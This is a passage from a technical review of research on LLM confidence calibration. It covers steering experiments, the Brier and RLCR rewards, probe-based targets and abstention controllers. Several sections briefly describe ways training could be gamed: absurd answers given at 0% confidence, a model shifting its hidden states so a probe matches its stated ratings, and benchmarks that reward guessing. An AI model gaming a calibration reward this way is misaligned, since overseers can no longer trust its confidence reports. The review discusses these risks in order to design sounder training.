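To test whether this information affects the decision, Kumaran computed a steering vector from hidden states at the token after the answer, using the 100 answers with the highest ratings and the 100 with the lowest. Kumaran also computed a similar vector for answer-token confidence, then subtracted the part of the rating vector that lay along this confidence vector. In layers 31 to 40, the two original vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48, so the subtraction left 88% to 94% of the rating vector's length.

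Kumaran added the resulting vector at the last token of the decision prompt, one layer at a time, scaled to 12% of the hidden state's length. On 200 new questions, Gemma 4 abstained more often when pushed towards low confidence and, to a smaller degree, less often when pushed towards high confidence. The part unique to answer-token confidence also changed how often it abstained.

Unlike the vector used earlier to steer Gemma 3, this one comes from text that mentions neither abstaining nor the letters A and B, so it can't simply be a stored preference for B. It could still happen to favour B when added at the end of the decision prompt. Swapping the letters would show whether it does.

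The evidence is otherwise limited. It comes from one model, and the paper shows the size of the effect only in a graph. If Gemma 4 abstained on the test questions at its usual rate, it withheld only about 30 of the 200 answers without steering, so steering it towards high confidence could have prevented at most that many abstentions. The paper also reports no comparison with a random vector.

Because of the subtraction, steering does not change the hidden state's position along the answer-token vector, but that vector may not capture all the evidence about correctness. The steering therefore shows that something related to ratings, and partly separate from answer-token confidence, can change the decision, but this could still be an estimate of correctness.

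Kumaran did not repeat the test in Gemma 3. The two vectors in that model had a cosine similarity of about 0.80, so the part unique to ratings would have been hard to interpret. Gemma 3 also had the largest gap in answer-token confidence, so the two kinds of confidence may be less distinct in that model.

### A poor estimate or a readiness to commit

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a simpler description. They gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas, including whether a patient had chronic kidney disease and whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet. For the most capable models, a single number inferred for each case predicted both kinds of response well, and adding a second number brought no detectable improvement.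 They interpret the single number as the model's degree of belief.

That would be a problem for the commitment account if ratings and decisions weighted correctness and readiness differently. But in Kumaran's version, both ratings and decisions depend on the same sum, so one number is enough there too. The cases also concerned outside events, not whether the model's own answer was right.

*Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models that handle images and text, and found that a user's repeated assertions could argue a model out of a correct answer. Yet no model's average stated confidence changed by more than 0.079 in any condition. Stated confidence should fall when wrong answers replace right ones if it is an estimate of correctness, but not necessarily if it expresses readiness to stand by the current answer. However, the average would also barely change if a model's ratings were always near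 the top of the scale.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that answer-token confidence strongly predicts which right answers a model will abandon when challenged. It doesn't fully explain them, though, because Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. It would be useful to check whether stated confidence predicts these cases.

Some evidence counts against a close link between models' confidence ratings and their readiness to stand by an answer. Ghosh and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between numerical ratings and the choice to answer or pass. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes other research in which models' bets, tool calls and responses to challenges often contradicted their stated confidence.

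Varying the penalty for a wrong answer should help to show whether a model's stated confidence is a poor estimate of correctness or a readiness to commit to the answer. A higher penalty gives the model a reason to withhold an answer but doesn't make the answer less likely to be right. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, confidence ratings stayed flat as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100 points, as they should if they estimate correctness. But the models also kept answering, so their readiness to commit hadn't changed either, and the result is consistent with both explanations.

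That study also shows that a model's ratings can contain information the model doesn't use when deciding whether to answer. When the researchers used GPT-5-mini's own ratings to determine whether it answered, its average score on Humanity's Last Exam under high penalties rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

In practice, both readings imply that an internal signal can drive a model's words and actions while indicating little about whether its answers are correct. Gemma 4's ratings predicted its decisions well, and steering along a direction derived from those ratings changed the decisions. Yet withholding 15% of its answers to the factual questions raised its accuracy on the rest only from 57.8% to 58.6%.

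You can't tell this from the size of the gap alone. On the science questions, gpt-oss-120B had a gap of 0.19, not far below Gemma 4's 0.26, but its ratings predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.77. Withholding 7% of its answers raised its accuracy from 86.1% overall to 89.4% on the rest.

Changing Kumaran's prompts could better test what the ratings mean. The warning about questions with no correct option strongly affected how often GPT-4o committed to its answers, but it appeared only in the decision prompt. Researchers could replace it with a statement that mistakes have serious consequences, which gives no information about the answer, and check that the model withholds more answers. They would then add the same statement to the rating prompt. If the ratings also fell, they would reflect readiness to commit. If the ratings stayed the same while the model withheld more answers, they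 would be better described as a poor estimate of correctness.

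## What a disconnect implies for training against overconfidence

Training that only lowers a model's confidence ratings makes it look better calibrated without helping anyone find its mistakes. Whether training can do more depends on why the ratings are too high, and the experiments leave at least four explanations open.

### Four diagnoses and their remedies

The model's hidden states may contain no signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The model may have such a signal, but one that doesn't affect the confidence it expresses, as Miao and Ungar argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. The signal may affect expressed confidence but with an upward bias, which would fit the circuit that Zhao and colleagues found. Or the model's confidence ratings may depend on a signal that tracks how ready it is to commit to an answer, as Kumaran proposes.

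There are also four obvious remedies. Relabelling applies a fixed conversion to the stated scores, for example by reading every 95% as 70%. In supervised tuning, the model trains on example answers with confidence ratings that researchers have chosen. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and ratings, and a reward strengthens the better ones. More knowledge would simply make the model wrong less often. The diagnoses predict different results:

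| Diagnosis | Relabelling | Supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning | More knowledge | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable signal | corrects the average only | corrects the average only | corrects the average only | fewer errors | neither probes nor repeated sampling can rank the answers |
| Signal doesn't reach the words | corrects the average only | improves ranking | improves ranking if the model tries varied ratings | fewer errors, still unflagged | a probe ranks answers well, ratings don't, and steering the signal leaves ratings unchanged |
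| Upward bias | fixes most of the problem | fixes most of the problem | fixes most of the problem | fewer errors, same bias | ratings rank answers as well as a probe does |
| Signal tracks commitment | corrects the average only | improves ranking if the targets reflect correctness | improves ranking if the reward reflects correctness | fewer errors, still unflagged | ratings fall when mistakes become costlier, although the answer is just as likely to be right |

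Higher accuracy can reduce calibration error even if a model's confidence ratings become no more informative. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about supplied paragraphs, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But the AUROC of the confidence ratings fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which is chance. A model that always states 100% confidence and is right 63% of the time has a calibration error of 0.37, so the trained model probably did something close to that.

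The diagnosis may also differ between subjects. The ratings of the forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied ranked its forecasts about as well as a probe did, which suggests that the ratings were biased upward. But on questions drawn from Al Jazeera, their AUROC was only 0.587. Relabelling could correct the average rating there, but the ratings would still be of little use for finding errors.

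### The mathematics of training on the Brier score

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. Its expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on what the model states. The second is zero only when q equals p, so a model gets the lowest expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

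Now let p vary between questions, with an average of p̄. If the model states the same confidence c every time, its average score is

average of p(1 − p) + variance of p + (c − p̄)²

The best constant is therefore p̄. Stating p for each question also removes the variance term, so the gain from using a perfect signal equals the variance of the true probabilities.

If a model is right on 90% of one half of its questions and 30% of the other half, the variance of p is 0.3², or 0.09.

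| Stated confidence | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every question | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 60% on every question | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 78% or 42%, from a signal that puts a fifth of the questions in the wrong half | 0.21 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90% or 30%, from a perfect signal | 0.15 | 0 | 0.81 |

Learning the right constant improves the score by 0.12, more than the further 0.09 that the perfect signal could add. The weaker signal could add only 0.03. Calibration error does not distinguish between the last three rows.

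A model may also learn the constant first because the signal has little effect on its ratings at the start. Suppose the log-odds of the rating are b + w·s, where the signal s is 0.1 for the easier questions and −0.1 for the harder ones, and w starts at zero. A training step changes b in proportion to the error in the rating, and w in proportion to that error times s. The model multiplies w by s again to produce the rating, so for errors of the same size, the signal changes the ratings only a hundredth as fast as b does.

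Reinforcement learning adds another obstacle, because a model can learn only from ratings it tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5 before such training. For a model choosing among fixed ratings, they derive

push towards a rating = its current probability × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

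Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence on 98% of its attempts and 30% confidence on the rest. If training uses the Brier score as a penalty, it pushes the model towards 30% with a strength of 0.008. If the model stated each confidence level half the time, the push would be 0.106, about 13 times as strong.

Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with Damani and colleagues' reward. Calibration error fell during training but AUROC didn't rise, and the model kept using only a few ratings for each question. In their final results, however, the same method raised average AUROC over eight maths benchmarks from 0.72 to 0.82, so the narrow range of ratings seems to have only limited the gain in ranking.

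### Training examples that contain no doubt

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli's choice of training examples left Gemma 3 4B with little to learn except to state the same confidence every time. Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and turned the number of right answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The preregistered plan was to train only on the 1,107 questions where the model's most common answer was right. That excluded nearly all the low targets, and 963 of the remaining questions had a target of 95%.

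The training failed. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of the model's ratings fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Almost every rating was still near the maximum.

Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back, which wasn't in the registered plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A copy of the model trained with the same targets shuffled between questions stayed at 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching low targets to questions the model got wrong.

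The rescued model used almost no ratings except 5% and 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated at 5% and 77.1% of those it rated at 95%, which gives a calibration error of about 0.18. Relabelling the two ratings as 22% and 77% would remove nearly all of that error. But accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before training, and the result comes from one training run on one model. Even the rescued ratings ranked answers less well than a probe on a middle layer's hidden states did before training (AUROC 0.837).

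### Rewarding right answers and honest ratings together

Damani and colleagues' method, called RLCR, uses the reward

reward = outcome − (stated confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states its true chance p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and rating it honestly.

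Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding calibration alone could teach a model to give deliberately absurd answers with 0% confidence. Under a Brier penalty, such an answer earns zero, while an answer honestly rated at 60% earns −0.24 on average. Their reward also rewards correctness, so the honest answer earns 0.36 on average and the absurd one still earns zero. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier penalty, the honest answer would earn about −0.07, and the absurd answer would again earn more.

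Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the prompt did. The model trained only for right answers had a calibration error of 0.37, which fell only to 0.34 when the researchers asked it to analyse its uncertainty before giving a rating. The model trained with RLCR had an error of 0.09 without this analysis and 0.03 with it.

The training questions may have made doubt unusually easy to learn. For two thirds of them, the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model could lower its rating when evidence was missing from the prompt, without having to detect a gap in its memory.

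Wang and colleagues widen the range of ratings before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 replies to each question and fine-tune the model on the target

target = ½ × share of replies that are right + ½ × outcome of this reply

If 20 of the 50 replies are right, each right reply gets a target of 0.7 and each wrong one gets 0.2, so the average target is still 0.4. Training uses equal numbers of examples for each target, and the model learns to copy the reasoning only from right replies. This teaches it to give low confidence to wrong replies without teaching it the reasoning that led to them.

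The training target is a compromise between how likely the model is to solve the question and whether its particular answer is right. *CALIBER* (2026) argues that a confidence rating should reflect the first if given before the answer and the second if given afterwards.

### Ratings that ignore the answer

A model's stated confidence could also fail to reflect its internal uncertainty because the model hardly uses its answer when rating it. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, had models rate up to 30 different answers to the same question and found that the ratings often barely changed. This alone doesn't show a fault, since two wrong answers should receive similar ratings. They also tested this more directly by replacing the answer with blank padding tokens, and the models still gave high ratings.

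The training uses questions the model can answer. Each example pairs the right answer with a wrong one sampled from the model. The training pushes the two ratings apart, with the right answer rated higher, and pushes their sum close to 1. After training, blanking out the answer lowered the ratings substantially.

The ratings clearly came to depend more on the answer, but weak dependence may be only part of the problem. ConfTuner, an earlier method, trains on a form of the Brier score and doesn't target this dependence. It still ranked answers better than ADVICE in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on all three question sets, though ADVICE ranked them better in Llama 3.1 8B.

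### Teaching a model to state a probe's score

If hidden states contain a signal that is missing from the model's words, a probe's score should make a good training target. The best test of this is in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, which fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of Qwen3-14B's answers, labelled with probe scores. This improved calibration on new types of question. Fine-tuning on the same kind of examples with the original ratings hardly changed it, so the improvement came from the scores.

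Training on the probe's scores also worked better than training on the share of sampled answers that were right, even though that share was the more accurate estimate of the model's performance on the training questions. On other question sets, training on the probe's scores gave an AUROC of 0.783 and a calibration error of 0.113, compared with 0.747 and 0.227 for the share. The researchers suggest that a model can learn to reproduce the probe's ranking because the information comes from its own hidden states. Some of the variation in measured accuracy isn't encoded there, so the model can only memorise it question by question.

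They tested this by mixing the two kinds of target, the probe's values and the measured accuracies. Keeping the probe's ranking but using the values of the measured accuracies cut the calibration error on other question sets from 0.228 to 0.145. Keeping the accuracy ranking but using the probe's values left the error at 0.233. A better ranking can therefore also improve the level of the ratings on new tasks, because the model has learned which kinds of question should get low ratings.

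### Gains in ranking, gains in level and transfer

The table gives results before and after each kind of training. The studies used different models and tests, so results can be fairly compared only within a row or between the three rows from Wang and colleagues.

| Training | AUROC, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | AUROC, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
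| RLCR on paragraph questions (Damani and colleagues) | 0.54 → 0.69 | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.54 → 0.68 | 0.40 → 0.21 |
| RLCR on maths (Wang and colleagues) | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.34 → 0.14 | 0.66 → 0.69 | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| Wider ratings on maths, supervised only (Wang and colleagues) | 0.72 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.14 | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.47 → 0.25 |
| Wider ratings, then RLCR (Wang and colleagues) | 0.72 → 0.86 | 0.34 → 0.09 | 0.66 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.18 |
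| ADVICE in Gemma 2 9B, other task MMLU (Seo and colleagues) | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.22 → 0.06 | 0.50 → 0.66 | 0.21 → 0.06 |
| Probe scores in Qwen3-14B (*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*) | 0.83 → 0.93 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.72 → 0.78 | 0.54 → 0.11 |

On the trained tasks, both the ranking and the level of the confidence ratings improve, which suggests that overconfidence is not purely an upward bias. Removing a fixed bias would leave the ranking unchanged, except that it would separate ratings that had bunched together at the top of the scale.

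In the supervised row from Wang and colleagues, the benefits of training transferred only partly to general questions. Calibration error nearly halved, but the ranking of answers by confidence got worse. Someone who looked only at calibration error would wrongly conclude that the model had become better at recognising its mistakes. Adding reinforcement learning reversed the loss in ranking.

Rescaling the original ratings also transfers poorly. For Qwen3-14B, a flexible rescaling fitted to trivia questions had a calibration error of 0.013 on new trivia but 0.274 on other question sets.

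Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, mainly train a different property, the match between stated confidence and the consistency of a model's repeated answers. The model also predicts how well its own ratings match. If its ratings match better than average, the training multiplies that part of the reward's advantage by

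1 + [1 − (predicted match − actual match)²]

A perfect prediction doubles it, while a prediction of 1 for an actual match of 0 leaves it unchanged.

The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and scored the match on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score on PopQA from 0.53 to 0.75 but lowered the average on nine other tasks from 0.54 to 0.48. With the added feedback, the score reached 0.85 on PopQA and between 0.82 and 0.86 on each of the other tasks. Part of this gain could come from giving the matching reward more weight, so doubling that weight without asking for predictions would be a useful comparison.

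The transfer is impressive, but a model that always repeats the same wrong answer can match its stated confidence to its consistency perfectly by stating 100%. The paper's Brier scores compare accuracy with the consistency of the answers, not with the stated ratings, so they don't show whether the trained ratings are better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Hidden states before and after training

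If a model's confidence ratings improve after training, the model may have learned to use a signal it already had, or training may have created a new one. Telling which happened requires comparing the model's hidden states before and after training.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* makes such a comparison at the token where the model states its confidence. The researchers passed hidden states from different layers through the output layer to see which confidence ratings each state made most likely. Calibration training mostly sharpened the pattern in the late layers. The states also formed a smoother line from low to high confidence, and most of the errors that remained after training had low ratings. The researchers take this to mean that the signal already existed and that training improved how the model puts it into words.

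That is consistent with a disconnect, but the evidence is descriptive. A model that gives more varied ratings must have more varied internal states at that token, whatever causes the variation.

Intervening would be more informative, as in the earlier work on Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to answer or delegate. The key test would compare the effect of the same push to the model's activations, along the original correctness direction, before and after training. If training connects a previously unused signal to the model's stated confidence, the push should change the ratings more than it did before. If training only removes an upward bias, the ratings should drop, but the push should change their log-odds by the same amount as before. If training builds a new signal, that signal might not respond to the push, and a new probe should then rank answers better than a probe on the original model did.

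### Hedging by topic

A model can learn which subjects it does badly in without learning to tell which of its answers are doubtful. Suppose it is right on 40% of medical questions and 80% of history questions, and it learns to state those figures as its confidence. With equal numbers of each, its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.71. But within each subject, the AUROC is 0.5 because every answer gets the same confidence.

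In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) fine-tuned ten open models, each with a probe, to predict the probability the model would give to the right option on multiple-choice questions. On new topics, the correlation between these predictions and accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the models stated before training.

On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed accuracy. On questions further away, they followed how strongly the model favoured one option, whether or not that option was right. For Qwen3.5-9B trained on medical questions and tested on new medical topics, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the strength of this preference and 0.81 with accuracy. They were high for many questions on which the model strongly favoured a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely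 resembled the training problems, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99.

Yax and colleagues suggest that models learn their track record on familiar kinds of question and otherwise rely on how settled, or concentrated, their answer is. The track record can flag errors even when the answer is settled, but it didn't carry over to other subjects. When the researchers placed the probe in the middle of the network, its link to concentration remained but its link to accuracy largely disappeared, which suggests that the information about concentration isn't just a by-product of the final output scores.

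The finding limits what connecting an internal signal can achieve, because better access to the hidden states won't reveal a false belief that looks like a true one there. For example, when Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in every order of the options, the probe that supplied the training scores still gave that answer an average score of 0.67. Only more knowledge or an outside check can fix such errors.

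Measuring AUROC within each subject, and within repeated answers to the same question, tests whether a model is hedging by topic. The Qwen probe that provided the training targets had an average AUROC of only 0.650 within repeated answers, so it was mostly useful for separating questions the model knew from those it didn't.

### Damaging the signal that supplies the target

A probe's score stops being independent evidence if training can change the hidden states that produce it. If researchers reward a model whenever its stated confidence matches the probe's current score, the model could learn to state that score. It could also keep saying 95% while training shifts its hidden states until the probe's score is 95% too.

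*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* avoids this by computing all the scores in advance from the original model, so the student's training can't alter them. The old probe may no longer work on the new model, though, so researchers should train a new probe with new labels and compare both probes and the stated ratings with actual outcomes. If the old probe agrees closely with the ratings but both have become worse at predicting errors, the training has made them consistent but degraded the signal.

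### Declining too often and rewarding guesses

A model that has learned only its average accuracy can't decline selectively. If it states 60% confidence on every question, it will answer everything when the threshold for answering is 50% and decline everything when the threshold is 75%. Training a model directly to decline has a similar risk. Cheang and colleagues found that Llama began to decline questions it had previously answered correctly after such training.

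*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than declining.

The incentive affects even a model that knows exactly which questions it is likely to get wrong. For the model that is right on 90% of half its questions and 30% of the rest, the average scores are:

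| Policy | No penalty for errors | Three points off for each error |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Answer only the easier half | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 |

Under the usual grading, a model that uses the signal to decline loses 0.15 points per question, but with the penalty, declining this way is the best policy. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing how existing benchmarks are scored, because adding a few separate tests for invented facts wouldn't change which behavior scores well on the main leaderboards.

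This remedy suits a model that has a usable uncertainty signal but has learned to answer anyway. It can't create a signal that is missing. If the only information available to a model is that its average accuracy is 60%, it would do best under the penalty by declining every question. The penalty also encourages declining without directly training the confidence ratings, so those need their own target or reward.

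### Leaving the model alone and adding a controller

An alternative to training is to let a separate program act on the model's ratings of its own confidence. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their chance of success before solving a problem and again afterwards. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but the models didn't consistently reason longer when they were less confident.

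Their controller uses both ratings to decide whether to accept an answer or ask for another attempt. For each model, they fit the decision rule on 100 separate problems, so the rule can correct for ratings that run too high. When the model tries again, it is given the earlier answers, their ratings and the reasons for doubt, but not the earlier reasoning, which might lead it to repeat a mistake. If there are several attempts, a final step picks one of them.

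This raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on 1,859 science, coding and visual problems from 48.3% to 56.9%, and the cost per question from $0.29 to $0.78. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 74.6% on the hardest coding problems but fell slightly on the easiest. Combining four attempts at every question reached only 53.7% overall and cost $1.42 per question.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the ratings, because the controller also gives the model feedback between attempts. Retrying the same number of randomly chosen questions with the same feedback would isolate it. The researchers hide the ratings from the final step, because ratings of different attempts at the same problem vary little and don't reliably identify the best one. The Qwen probe was similarly much better at finding hard questions than at choosing among answers to them.

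A controller is a good choice when the ratings rank questions reasonably well, whatever their overall level. It avoids the accuracy losses that some training methods caused, and it can't damage the internal signal. But it needs ratings that carry some information about correctness, so it would do little for Gemma 3 4B, which had an AUROC of 0.554 before training. If ratings mainly track commitment, the controller would use its extra attempts on low-commitment answers, including some that were right, and accept wrong answers with high commitment. The model's wording also stays as overconfident as before, unless the controller rewrites it or steers the hidden states while the model answers.
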